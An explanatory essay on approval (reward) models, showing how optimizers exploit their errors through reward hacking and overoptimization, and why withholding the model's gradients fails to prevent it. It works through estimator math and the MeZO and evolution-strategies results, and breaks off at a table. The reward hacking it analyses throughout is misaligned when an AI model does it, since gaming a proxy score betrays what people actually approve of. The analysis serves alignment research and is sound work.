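# Why withholding an approval model's gradients does not stop systems from being optimized against it

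## Approval models, their gradients, and the case for withholding them

An approval model is a machine-learning model that predicts how much people would approve of something, such as an answer to a question, a picture or a plan of action. It takes another AI system's output and returns a single number, the score. Developers use approval models where asking people would be too slow or too expensive. For example, a chatbot or an image generator may produce millions of outputs during training, far more than any group of people could judge, so an approval model scores them instead. A model used this way is usually called a "reward model", because the training procedure treats the score as a reward to increase. Developers also use approval models to choose among finished outputs and to screen out bad ones.

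Systems trained on an approval model's scores often learn to raise them in ways that people do not approve of. One possible protection is to give the system the scores but withhold the approval model's gradients, the derivatives that show how to change an output to raise its score. How well this works depends on how an optimizer finds the approval model's errors, and therefore on how those errors arise.

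### Learning from comparisons

Training an approval model begins with human comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one, because people compare responses more reliably than they grade them. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of ImageReward, an approval model for pictures, collected about 137,000 such judgments from experts. In experiments on language models, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

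To get from comparisons to scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden quality r(x, y), and that the chance of an annotator preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference in quality:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the approval model's weights to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), a penalty that is larger when the rejected response has the higher score. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on score differences. Adding five points to every score would not change the predicted preferences, so a score is meaningful only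 in comparison with the scores of other responses.

The score only approximates true approval, meaning what people would judge on full consideration. Some of the error comes from the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that annotators work to instructions and under time pressure, and may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer. Their preferences can also be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, when different features decide different comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists this as one way people violate the Bradley–Terry assumption, since no assignment of scores can reproduce a circle. Annotators also disagree with one another. Training pools their answers into one score, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that the result is not a neutral "human preference", because it depends on how the developers sampled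 the comparisons and which loss function they chose.

The model also errs because the comparisons cover only a tiny part of all possible outputs, and it extrapolates everywhere else. This matters most once something starts to optimize the score. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) measured one such gap using 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one containing visual artifacts such as duplicated limbs or distorted objects. HPS, a widely used approval model for pictures, scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs and the flawed one higher in 94, which is close to chance. ImageReward did better, with 133 right, 62 wrong and 7 ties. A popular predictor of aesthetic quality did worse than chance, favoring the flawed picture 118 times. Hong and colleagues chose HPS because it correlates strongly with human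 preference, so a model can agree with people on most ordinary pictures and still miss a fault that any of them would notice.

### Drexler's proposal

Approval models could do more than train chatbots and image generators. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of task-focused services, including services that develop new services. It proposes that predictive models of human approval should guide both how developers build these services and what the services do. The models would supply common-sense defaults and rule out plans that people would object to. Drexler would train them on much more than paired comparisons. Following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he notes that news, fiction, advice columns, court records and works of moral philosophy all record what people do and what others think of it. He also suggests a crowd-sourced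 contest in which participants try to "fool the AI" with difficult cases, so that developers can train the models on their mistakes.

Drexler writes that criteria for approval may be fairly simple for a self-driving car but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. An approval model can judge only a plan's predicted consequences, so it may approve a plan whose harm nobody foresaw. When a model predicts that people would care about a plan but can't confidently predict whether they would approve, he would have the system ask a person.

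Drexler says that separating development from application can insulate approval models from "perverse feedback loops involving self-modification". A deployed translation service, for example, need not contain the machinery that builds and retrains AI systems, and without that machinery it has no obvious way to alter the model that judges it. Drexler's remark is about systems that modify themselves, and he does not claim that withholding gradients is enough. A system can also leave the approval model unchanged and become good at producing whatever that model overrates. Gradient isolation, in which the optimizer receives scores but never reward gradients, is a measure against this. Drexler's contest gives some reason to doubt that it works, since participants would have only the model's answers to go on and he still expects them to find errors.

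### Reward gradients and three kinds of access

Suppose a photo editor has two dials, contrast x and color saturation y, and an approval model scores the photo by the formula r(x, y) = 4x − x² + 3y. The reward gradient is the list of partial derivatives, here (4 − 2x, 3). With both dials at 1, the score is 6 and the gradient is (2, 3), so a small turn of the contrast dial raises the score by twice the size of the turn, and a small turn of the saturation dial raises it by three times. Moving the dials in those proportions, to 1.2 and 1.3, raises the score to 7.26, and to a first approximation no other move of the same length gains more. A real picture of 512 by 512 pixels in three colors has 786,432 numbers to adjust instead of two, and one backward pass through a neural network gives the derivative for every one of them.

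An optimizer is any procedure that searches for high-scoring outputs or trains a system to produce them. With full access, it can use the approval model's weights and compute reward gradients. With score-only access, it can only make queries, each of which submits an output and returns a score. Gradient isolation restricts the optimizer to queries but does not by itself limit how many it makes. The strictest arrangement gives the optimizer no feedback, and the scores go only to people who want to know how training went. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) used the approval models ImageReward and PickScore in this way to check generators trained against HPS. The arrangement no longer holds once a developer uses the scores to choose which training run to keep, because the developer is then searching with them.

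Reward backpropagation needs full access to the approval model. The generator makes a picture, the approval model scores it, and the chain rule carries the reward gradient back from the pixels into the generator's weights. Ding and Jin (2024), in *Generative Diffusion Modeling*, write the update as the product ∇ₓR(x) · ∇_θG_θ(ε), where R is the score and G_θ(ε) is the picture x that a generator with weights θ makes from random noise ε. The first factor gives the change to each pixel that would raise the score, and the second converts that into changes to the weights. Most generators in this research are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it over many steps, and carrying the gradient back through every step takes a lot of memory. ReFL, an early method of this kind, therefore scores a one-step prediction of the finished picture. DRaFT scores the finished picture but usually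 carries the gradient back through only the last step or steps.

A policy gradient needs only the approval model's scores. The generator draws a batch of pictures, the approval model scores each one, and training makes the pictures that beat the batch average more probable and the rest less so. Training uses the gradient of the generator's own log-probabilities, multiplied by the score, and anyone who holds the generator can compute that gradient without seeing inside the approval model. DDPO, the best-known version for diffusion models, treats each denoising step as a decision with a known Gaussian distribution, which makes the probabilities easy to compute. These methods can even optimize quantities with no usable gradient, such as how well a picture compresses. They use many queries, however. Zhang and colleagues scored 2,048 pictures in each training iteration.

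Search can work without changing the generator's weights. Its simplest form is best-of-n, which draws n outputs, queries the approval model once for each and keeps the highest-scoring one. More elaborate searches alter the best candidates found so far and query the model again.

### When the score and approval part ways

Each of these methods raises the score, and up to a point true approval usually rises with it. The photo editor shows how the score can keep rising while true approval falls. Suppose true approval is 4x − x² + 3y − y², so that people like richer color only up to a saturation of 1.5. The annotators happened to compare only muted photos, where the more colorful one usually did look better, so the approval model did not learn the −y² term. With contrast at 2 and saturation at 1.5, true approval is at its maximum of 6.25 and the score is 8.5. If saturation increases to 4, the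 score rises to 16 and true approval drops to zero.

Overoptimization means raising a score past the point where true approval stops rising. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) define the term more narrowly, as the regime in which a higher score strictly lowers the true reward, and call this an extreme form of the law. The phrase "reward hacking", common in work on image generators, has much the same meaning as overoptimization.

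Researchers often measure how hard a system has optimized by its KL divergence, which is how far the distribution of its outputs has moved from where it started. If π is the optimized distribution and π₀ the original one, the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs y drawn from π. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and identical distributions give zero. For best-of-n the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so keeping the best of 1,000 outputs gives about 5.9 nats and the best of 60,000 about 10. Many training methods penalize KL divergence to keep a system near its starting point, but it is a poor measure for comparing one method with another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for similar gains, and noted that a system can drift in directions that affect neither the score nor its true quality.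 A fair test of gradient isolation would therefore bring both optimizers to the same score and then compare their true approval.

### The case for gradient isolation

The argument for withholding gradients draws on adversarial attacks on neural networks. An attacker who has an image classifier's gradient can directly compute a change to a picture that is too small for a person to see but still changes the classifier's label. Kim and Sim argue that reward hacking in image generators is a form of the same attack. They trained the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 against HPS by reward backpropagation and tracked sharpness, their term for how far the score drops after one small step against the gradient. As sharpness rose, quality scores from the two checking models fell, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. Taking gradients from a flattened version of the reward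 reduced the hacking. On their account, a sharp reward surface has steep directions that lead to isolated points where the score is high but the picture is bad, and the raw gradient steers the generator straight toward them.

If that is right, an optimizer without gradients has no direct way to tell which changes to an image would raise its score. A policy-gradient method can only reinforce images that the generator produces. A faint pattern of noise that fools the approval model may be so improbable that it would not appear in a billion samples. Even if it did, a single score would not show which of the image's 786,432 numbers were responsible. Reward backpropagation does not depend on sampling the pattern first, because the derivatives show how changing each number would affect the score. The owner of an approval model can also count, cap or cut off queries, whereas anyone with a copy of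 the weights can compute gradients unobserved.

Work on image generators lends this some support. In their survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), Liu, Shao and colleagues credit reward backpropagation with better sample efficiency than reinforcement learning, but warn that a differentiable reward risks overoptimization, where pictures score high but are of lower quality. Zhang and colleagues hypothesized in 2024 that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because both methods use the approval model's own gradients. Their human raters did prefer pictures from policy-gradient training, but Hong and colleagues still reported the explanation as a hypothesis in 2026. Kim and Sim's experiment does not settle the matter, because every generator in their sharpness measurement trained on gradients, so it cannot show how an optimizer with only scores would have performed on the same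 surface.

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for diffusion models, offers a rival explanation. It lists both policy gradients and reward backpropagation as standard methods, and attributes reward hacking to the approval model being an imperfect proxy, whichever method is used. The photo editor example fits this explanation. Somebody who can only turn the dials and read the score will take longer to find the best settings, but will still keep turning up the saturation, because the score rises every time. The evidence needs to show whether gradient isolation changes where optimization against a real approval model ends, or only how much work it takes to get there.

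## Theory: how scores alone reveal the direction a gradient would give

An optimizer with the reward gradient can compute how to adjust a generator's weights to raise its average score. If it has only scores, it can still estimate this adjustment, and under fairly mild conditions its estimates are correct on average. But they vary much more than estimates made with the gradient, so the optimizer needs more queries to get an accurate one.

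### Two estimators of one gradient

Let θ stand for the generator's weights, p_θ(x) for the probability density of an output x, and R(x) for the approval model's score. The quantity to raise is the expected score:

J(θ) = E[R(x)], averaged over outputs x from p_θ.

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) starts from this objective and presents both PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and reward backpropagation as ways to pursue it. Both methods need ∇_θJ, the derivative of the expected score with respect to every weight. Nobody can average over all possible outputs, so both methods estimate ∇_θJ from a sample.

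The pathwise estimator uses the fact that a generator makes its output from random noise, x = G_θ(ε), and that the distribution of the noise does not depend on the weights. The derivative can therefore move inside the average:

∇_θJ = E[∇ₓR(x) · ∇_θG_θ(ε)].

This is the reward-backpropagation update, averaged over the noise. It contains ∇ₓR, which is exactly what gradient isolation withholds.

The score-function estimator starts by writing the average as an integral, J(θ) = ∫ p_θ(x) R(x) dx. Only p_θ depends on the weights, so differentiating gives ∫ R(x) ∇_θp_θ(x) dx. Since ∇_θp_θ equals p_θ ∇_θ log p_θ, this is again an average over the generator's own outputs:

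∇_θJ = E[R(x) ∇_θ log p_θ(x)].

This is the policy gradient, and it contains no derivative of R. (Statisticians call ∇_θ log p_θ the "score function", which is unrelated to the approval model's score.) In reinforcement learning the estimator is called REINFORCE, but it is older than that name. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca et al., 2019) traces it to several groups in the 1960s, including one working on the design of stable nuclear reactors.

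Mohamed and colleagues also write the estimator as a covariance between R(x) and ∇_θ log p_θ(x), which makes it easier to see why it works. If the outputs that become more likely when a weight increases also tend to score above average, the covariance is positive and the optimizer increases the weight, without needing any information about why those outputs scored well.

Some methods labeled "policy gradient" need more than scores. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a pathwise method that needs the reward gradient, and adopts that method because its estimates vary less.

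### When the two averages agree

Both formulas are exact expressions for ∇_θJ, so they are equal wherever both derivations are valid. A Gaussian example shows this directly. Suppose the output is a single number x with mean μ and variance 1, and the optimizer controls μ. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to μ is x − μ, so the score-function estimator averages R(x)(x − μ). Because the Gaussian density satisfies p′(x) = −(x − μ)p(x), integration by parts turns ∫ R(x)(x − μ)p(x) dx into ∫ R′(x)p(x) dx, which is the average slope of the score. The optimizer can therefore estimate this slope without access to R′, by multiplying each score by the output's deviation from μ and averaging the results.

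This is Stein's identity. *A Stein Identity for q-Gaussians with Bounded Support* (2026) gives the version for many dimensions, which requires R to be differentiable and the average sizes of R and its gradient to be finite. *Malliavin Calculus as Stochastic Backpropogation* (2026) uses integration by parts to derive both estimators for more general distributions. The Gaussian case matters because diffusion models commonly add Gaussian noise at each denoising step.

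The pathwise estimator needs a differentiable score and a differentiable route from noise to output. The score-function estimator needs probabilities that change smoothly with the weights, and a range of possible outputs that does not depend on them. Mohamed and colleagues show how the score-function estimator can fail when the range does change. Suppose the output is uniform between 0 and θ, and the score equals the output. The average score is θ/2, so the true derivative is 1/2, but the estimator averages −1/2. Raising θ lowers the probability density over the old range and adds new outputs above it, and the estimator accounts only for the lower density. Gaussian noise avoids the problem because it gives every output some probability.

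Training methods depart from these formulas to save memory. DRaFT's shortened backward pass drops terms from the pathwise gradient. ReFL relies on one-step predictions, which Kang and colleagues show can be badly wrong early in denoising. The equality holds for the ideal estimators, but a comparison between actual methods also includes the effects of such shortcuts.

### An example with 1,000 dimensions

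Suppose a generator outputs lists of 1,000 numbers, each with variance 1, and the optimizer controls their means, μ, which all start at zero. The approval model's score is x₁ + x₂, while true approval is x₁ + x₂ − 0.1x₂². As with the photo editor's saturation dial, the score omits the term that makes too much x₂ bad. The other 998 numbers affect neither the score nor true approval.

The exact gradient of the expected score is (1, 1, 0, …, 0) everywhere, so exact ascent raises the first two means equally. When both equal s, the expected score is 2s and expected true approval is 2s − 0.1s² − 0.1, where the final 0.1 comes from the random variation in x₂. As the score rises steadily from 0, true approval climbs from −0.1 to a peak of 9.9 at a score of 20, then falls to −0.1 at 40 and −30.1 at 60.

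An optimizer with the reward gradient gets the exact direction from a single output, because the score is linear. An optimizer with only scores draws N outputs and averages (R(x) − b)(x − μ), where b is a baseline, here the current average score. Subtracting b reduces the estimate's scatter without changing its average, since ∇_θ log p_θ averages to zero. At an expected score of 20, leaving out the baseline would require about 200 times as many queries for the same accuracy.

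With the baseline, the estimate from one output is (ε₁ + ε₂)ε, where ε = x − μ. Its average is (1, 1, 0, …, 0), as it should be. Its squared length averages 2(d + 2), where d is the number of dimensions, while the true gradient has squared length 2. Subtracting one from the other and dividing by N gives

expected squared error ÷ squared length of the gradient = (d + 1)/N.

With about 1,000 queries, the estimate's error is therefore as long as the gradient itself. With 100,000 queries, the error falls to a tenth of the gradient's length.

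This makes the score-only optimizer look worse off than it is, because the error spreads over all 1,000 coordinates and only two of them matter. In each of those two, an estimate from 1,000 queries is typically off by only about 5%. Suppose the optimizer takes ten steps, each time moving μ by an estimate from 100 fresh queries. On average it reaches a score of 20 and a true approval of 9.87, compared with 9.90 for exact ascent. Ten more steps, for a total of 2,000 queries, raise the average score to 40 but lower true approval to −0.16, compared with −0.10 for exact ascent.

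The noise does add drift in the 998 coordinates that affect nothing. By the time the score reaches 20, that drift is about as long as the useful movement, and the KL divergence from the starting distribution is about 200 nats, compared with 100 for exact ascent. Measured by KL divergence, the score-only optimizer would look twice as aggressive as exact ascent here, even though the score is the same and true approval is almost the same.

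Adding a KL penalty also leaves both optimizers with the same optimum. Uehara and colleagues give the distribution that maximizes expected score minus α times the KL divergence from the original distribution p₀, which is proportional to p₀(x) exp(R(x)/α). This formula contains scores but no reward gradients. In the example, both means of this distribution are 1/α, so any successful optimizer stops at a score of 20 when α = 0.1, which is the best place to stop, and continues to 40 when α = 0.05.

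By the same arithmetic, an optimizer can find a faint pattern of noise that fools the approval model without ever sampling the whole pattern, provided that a partial match changes the score. This matters because one argument for gradient isolation is that sampling would almost never turn up such a pattern. Suppose the score now rewards a pattern spread across all 1,000 coordinates, so that R(x) is the overlap between x and the pattern. A random output has less than one chance in 10⁶⁰ of matching the pattern even moderately well, with a correlation above one half. The error formula is still (d + 1)/N, because rotating the coordinates changes nothing in the derivation. Every output contains a little of the pattern or a little of its opposite, which shifts its score, and 100,000 scores are enough to reconstruct the pattern to within 10%.

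### Finite differences

An optimizer can also deliberately change an output and measure how the score changes. The photo editor's score was 4x − x² + 3y, which is 6 with both dials at 1. Raising contrast by 0.01 gives 6.0199, and raising saturation by 0.01 instead gives 6.03. Dividing each change in score by 0.01 gives an estimated gradient of (1.99, 3), while the true gradient is (2, 3). This estimate takes three queries. The method needs one query for the starting point and one for each number in the output, so a picture with 786,432 numbers takes 786,433 queries.

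One can instead move every number at once in a random direction u. The estimate is the change in score divided by the step size h, multiplied by u:

[R(x + hu) − R(x)]/h · u.

With the photo editor, moving both dials up gives a slope of 5 and an estimate of (5, 5). Moving contrast up and saturation down gives a slope of −1 and an estimate of (−1, 1). Neither estimate is close to the gradient, (2, 3), but their average equals it. The average is equal to the gradient whenever the components of u are uncorrelated and have mean zero and variance one.

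This is the score-function estimator again. *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (Nesterov, 2011) shows that, for Gaussian directions u, subtracting R(x) from R(x + hu) does not change the average of R(x + hu)u/h. Without the subtraction, the expression is REINFORCE for a Gaussian centered at x with standard deviation h, and R(x) is the baseline. Both expressions average to the gradient of a smoothed score, which is the mean of R over a small Gaussian cloud around x. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes that the estimator is unbiased for the smoothed function but biased for the original. If R is smooth, shrinking h makes this bias as small as desired.

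### The dimension factor

Methods that use only function values are called zeroth-order methods, and optimization theorists have compared how much computation they and gradient methods need for decades. Nesterov recalls that zeroth-order methods fell out of use because researchers showed in the early 1980s that a computer can obtain all the partial derivatives of a function with at most about four times the computation needed to evaluate it once, however many variables it has. Gradient isolation prevents an optimizer from obtaining the approval model's derivatives this way.

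For convex problems, Nesterov proved that random-direction methods usually need at most n times as many iterations as standard gradient methods, where n is the number of variables. The journal version, *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* (Nesterov and Spokoiny, 2015), gives the same factor. The extra iterations are needed because the gradient estimates are longer and noisier than the true gradient, which forces the optimizer to take shorter steps. With Gaussian directions and a very small probing step, the average squared length of the estimates is at most n + 4 times that of the true gradient (the 1,000-dimensional example gave d + 2).

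Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, showed that the factor of d is unavoidable for a broad class of problems. They studied convex problems in which each evaluation involves random data, and allowed the optimizer two function values per iteration under the same draw of the data. After k iterations, the remaining error is proportional to 1/√k with gradients and √(d/k) with pairs of values, so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² and d/ε² iterations respectively. They also proved that no algorithm restricted to pairs of values can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor on the hardest problems in the class.

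More queries per iteration recover the convergence rate lost by not having gradients. With m queries, the error grows by a factor of roughly √(1 + d/m), so d queries per step are about as good as a gradient. Duchi and colleagues point out that gradients would have no advantage if computing each partial derivative took as much work as computing a function value. In their analysis, gradients help because backpropagation computes them efficiently, not because they have any special power to find better solutions.

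If the optimizer gets only one noisy value per draw of the data, the number of iterations it needs can rise to d²/ε², because it can no longer cancel the noise by comparing two points. An approval model that always gives the same output the same score allows such comparisons. Adding fresh noise to every score would make them harder. Even then, Duchi and colleagues note that single values generally do about as well as pairs when the objective is linear.

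### When only a few directions matter

Zeroth-order training of a large model can need far fewer iterations than these bounds allow. For a language model with 13 billion weights, the bounds allow up to 13 billion times as many iterations as training with gradients. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested a zeroth-order method called MeZO in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*. MeZO nudges all the weights in a random direction, measures the loss, nudges them the opposite way, measures again, and moves along that direction in proportion to the difference. They ran it for 20,000 steps on the 13-billion-parameter model OPT-13B, compared with 625 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. On 7 of 11 tasks it came within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning or beat it. On the 350-million-parameter RoBERTa-large they used 100,000 steps against 1,000. The ratios of 32 and 100 are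 rough guides at best, since the two methods used different optimizers, but they are far smaller than the number of weights.

Their explanation is based on the curvature of the loss. A step of size η lowers the loss by an amount proportional to η, but curvature raises it by an amount proportional to η² times the curvature and the squared length of the gradient estimate. The classical analysis assumes that every direction may be as sharply curved as the worst one, so noise in any direction could raise the loss. In the 1,000-dimensional example the score has no curvature, so drift in 998 coordinates did not lower it. A neural network lies somewhere between these extremes. Malladi and colleagues measure its position by the effective rank, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest one. If one direction has curvature 10 and 999 others have curvature 0.01, the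 effective rank is about 2. They prove that when the effective rank near the current weights is at most r, the slowdown is proportional to r and does not depend on the number of weights.

Malladi and colleagues could not measure the effective rank of a large language model because doing so would take too much computation, so this part of the argument rests on an assumption supported by indirect evidence. Earlier studies found that the curvature of trained networks is concentrated in a few directions, and that fine-tuning can succeed while adjusting fewer than 200 parameters. Malladi and colleagues also found that tuning a small subset of the weights was not substantially faster than tuning all of them, as one would expect if the number of weights did not limit the speed. *Elucidating Subspace Perturbation in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) argues that a weaker version of the assumption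 is enough. Some such assumption does seem necessary, because smoothness alone does not guarantee convergence in high dimensions, a warning that *Learning a Zeroth-Order Optimizer for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2025) repeats from Malladi and colleagues' analysis.

Evolution strategies also train models using only scores. They randomly perturb copies of a model, score each copy, and move the weights toward the copies that scored well. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned all the weights of billion-parameter language models this way. According to *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), they needed a population of only 30, where researchers had long assumed it would take thousands. Thirty random directions cannot accurately estimate a gradient with billions of components. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) found that in three test cases the perturbed copies did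 worse than the original model for nearly all of training, yet the model kept improving. A possible reason is that a random change to a trained network mostly does damage, and does about the same amount to every copy. Subtracting the average score removes the shared damage and leaves the differences between copies, which contain information about the slope.

The savings depend on starting from a well-trained model. MeZO worked only when Malladi and colleagues phrased each task as a text prompt, which made the task resemble what the model had already learned to do. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that pretraining, unlike fine-tuning, needs large populations. Training against an approval model usually means fine-tuning a capable generator, so this limitation offers the approval model's owner little protection. However, MeZO's main experiments minimized an ordinary training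 loss, and none of its experiments used a learned approval model. The results suggest that score-only optimization of large models is practical, but they don't show whether an approval model's errors lie in the few directions that such an optimizer finds quickly.

### Where the argument gives out

The two estimators agree on average at any given setting of the weights. Real scores are not convex, so they can have many separate peaks, and two runs that start at the same point may climb different ones. For non-convex functions, Nesterov's guarantees cover only convergence to stationary points, where the gradient is zero, and such a point may not be the highest peak or even a peak. Exact gradient ascent has the same weakness. The theory therefore predicts that both optimizers tend toward the same kinds of error, but not that any two runs will end on the same output.

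The agreement also requires both optimizers to average over the same randomness. A policy gradient averages over a generator's outputs, while evolution strategies average over perturbed weights. The objective of evolution strategies is therefore the expected score across nearby models, and a peak that disappears when the weights shift slightly contributes little to it. This may be relevant to the report by Qiu and colleagues that evolution strategies were less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. Both methods can work from scores alone, so gradient isolation cannot explain the difference, but the result does show that the choice of optimizer can matter.

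Jumps in the score put the gradient user at a disadvantage. Suppose the approval model returns 1 if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward gradient is zero wherever it exists, so the pathwise estimate is zero. Yet raising the mean raises the expected score at a rate of about 0.4, and the score-function estimator estimates this rate correctly. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) shows the same bias in simulated physics, where contact between objects creates jumps, and finds that very steep slopes can mislead the pathwise estimator in a similar way when samples are limited. How often this matters is less clear. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) found that on practical robotics tasks, controlling variance often mattered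 more than detecting jumps.

Neural approval models are usually continuous but can be very steep, and steepness erodes the pathwise estimator's main advantage. Mohamed and colleagues explain that the steepest slope of the score limits the estimator's variance, whatever the number of dimensions. In their one-dimensional tests, the pathwise estimator had lower variance than the score-function estimator at first, but higher variance as the peaks became sharper. Gradients are therefore not sure to give the better estimate on a sharp reward surface, which Kim and Sim associate with reward hacking.

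Optimizers that rely on scores do worse when the scores are coarse. When Malladi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large with MeZO on plain accuracy instead of a smooth loss, its result on SST-2, a sentiment classification test, hardly changed, falling from 93.3% to 92.7%. On TREC, a question classification test, it fell from 94.3% to 68.6%, still well above the untrained model's 32%. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trace part of the difficulty to ties. If two perturbed copies get the same number of answers right, their scores are equal and the pair gives no direction. They also found that part of the apparent need for larger populations came from how the software normalized the scores. With normalization off, a population of two improved capable models even on right-or-wrong scores.

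In theory, gradient isolation is most likely to help when the score has narrow peaks. If the approval model adds a large bonus only when the overlap with the pattern spread over 1,000 coordinates exceeds 10, an output from the starting distribution has a chance below one in 10²² of earning it, so no realistic number of queries would find the bonus. An optimizer with gradients would not find it from there either, because the score is flat wherever its samples land. Access to gradients makes a difference when the slope leading to the peak is faint but not zero. Backpropagation measures a faint slope as precisely as a steep one. In a score-only estimate, the noise in each coordinate after N queries is about the length of the whole gradient divided by √N, so a component one-thousandth as long as the gradient takes around a million queries to stand out. Gradient isolation should therefore delay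 the exploitation of errors with faint slopes far more than errors with steep ones. The delay may not last, because faint slopes make up a larger share of the gradient once the steeper ones have leveled off.

A limit on queries restricts how accurately the optimizer can estimate the direction, but not how far it can move. In the original example, 1,000 queries give each of the two coordinates that matter to within about 5%, and the optimizer can then take one step of any length, to a score of 20, 40 or 400. On a real approval model, curvature would make so long a step unreliable, and the optimizer would have to stop and query again. The number of queries needed depends on the approval model's shape, which its owner does not usually know. Researchers are also reducing that number. *GRZO* (2026) draws several random directions from the forward passes that MeZO uses for one, and cuts the variance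 of the estimate in proportion.

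## Theory: why selecting on a flawed score fails whichever method selects

Overoptimization can happen without a gradient, or even an estimate of one. Someone who draws many outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one tends to keep an output that the approval model overrates. The loss of true approval depends on how the model's errors are distributed and how strict the selection is.

### Selecting without any gradient

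Best-of-n is the clearest case, since it uses neither reward gradients nor the gradient of the generator's log-probabilities. Its KL divergence from the generator, log n − (n − 1)/n, can be derived from ranks. An output's rank, u, is the fraction of the generator's outputs that score lower, so a single draw's rank is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of this density is log n + (n − 1) log u, and the KL divergence is its average over winners. Log u averages −1/n over winners, which gives the formula.

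The derivation assumes that draws never tie or repeat. Earlier papers had treated the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is in general only an upper bound. In their example, a generator outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the reward favors 1. Selection can at most make the output always 1, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact when the generator is unlikely to produce the same output twice in n draws. For example, if no output has a probability above one in a billion, their bound puts the error at n = 1,000 below 0.002 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the upper bound to continuous outputs, such as those of diffusion models.

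### When approval and error are both normal

Suppose an output's true approval V and the approval model's error X are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is V + X, which has variance 2. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51, so the best of 100 scores averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. V and X have the same distribution, so the winner's true approval and its error each average half of that, about 1.77.

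With n = 10,000, the winner's score averages about 5.45 and its true approval about 2.72. The overestimate has grown from 1.77 to 2.72, but true approval has grown by just as much. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the overestimate to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually someone who has overestimated the item's value. A growing overestimate means that the score has become a worse guide to the output's quality, but it does not by itself mean that the output is getting worse.

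According to the general formula from Gao and colleagues, when true approval (V) and error (X) are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of score brings Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)) points of true approval. If the error had a quarter of the variance of true approval, 80% of any increase in the score would be an increase in true approval.

Outputs with score s have an average true approval of s/2 under any method that treats outputs with equal scores alike, not just best-of-n. The optimum under a KL penalty treats them alike because it reweights the generator's outputs by exp(R/α), which depends only on the score. If an optimizer can shift the means of V and X, exact gradient ascent gives the same split here, because the gradient of their sum is (1, 1) and both means rise equally. When the average score reaches 3.55, average true approval is about 1.77, as it was for the best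 of 100.

Gao and colleagues conclude from their formula that if all errors were like this, optimization would never lower true approval. Since true approval did fall in their experiments, they look for another kind of error. They mainly suspect failures on outputs unlike the training data, as with the photo editor's saturation dial.

### When a few errors are enormous

True approval kept rising in the normal example because large normal errors are rare. An output can score 10 with 5 points of approval and 5 of error, which has a probability density proportional to e⁻²⁵. It can also score 10 with no approval and 10 points of error, but that density is proportional to e⁻⁵⁰. Very high scores therefore come mostly from outputs that are both good and overrated.

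This reverses when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. A very high score then most likely comes from a single enormous error on an otherwise ordinary output.

Suppose V and X are as before, but one output in 1,000 also has a flaw, unrelated to true approval, that adds a bonus to its score. The bonus is at least 1,000 points, and the chance that it exceeds b points is (1,000/b)³. With probability 0.999ⁿ, best-of-n draws no flawed output and the earlier result applies. Otherwise, it almost always selects the output with the biggest bonus, whose true approval averages about zero, the same as for an output picked at random.

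| n | KL divergence (nats) | Score, normal error | True approval, normal error | True approval, with rare bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
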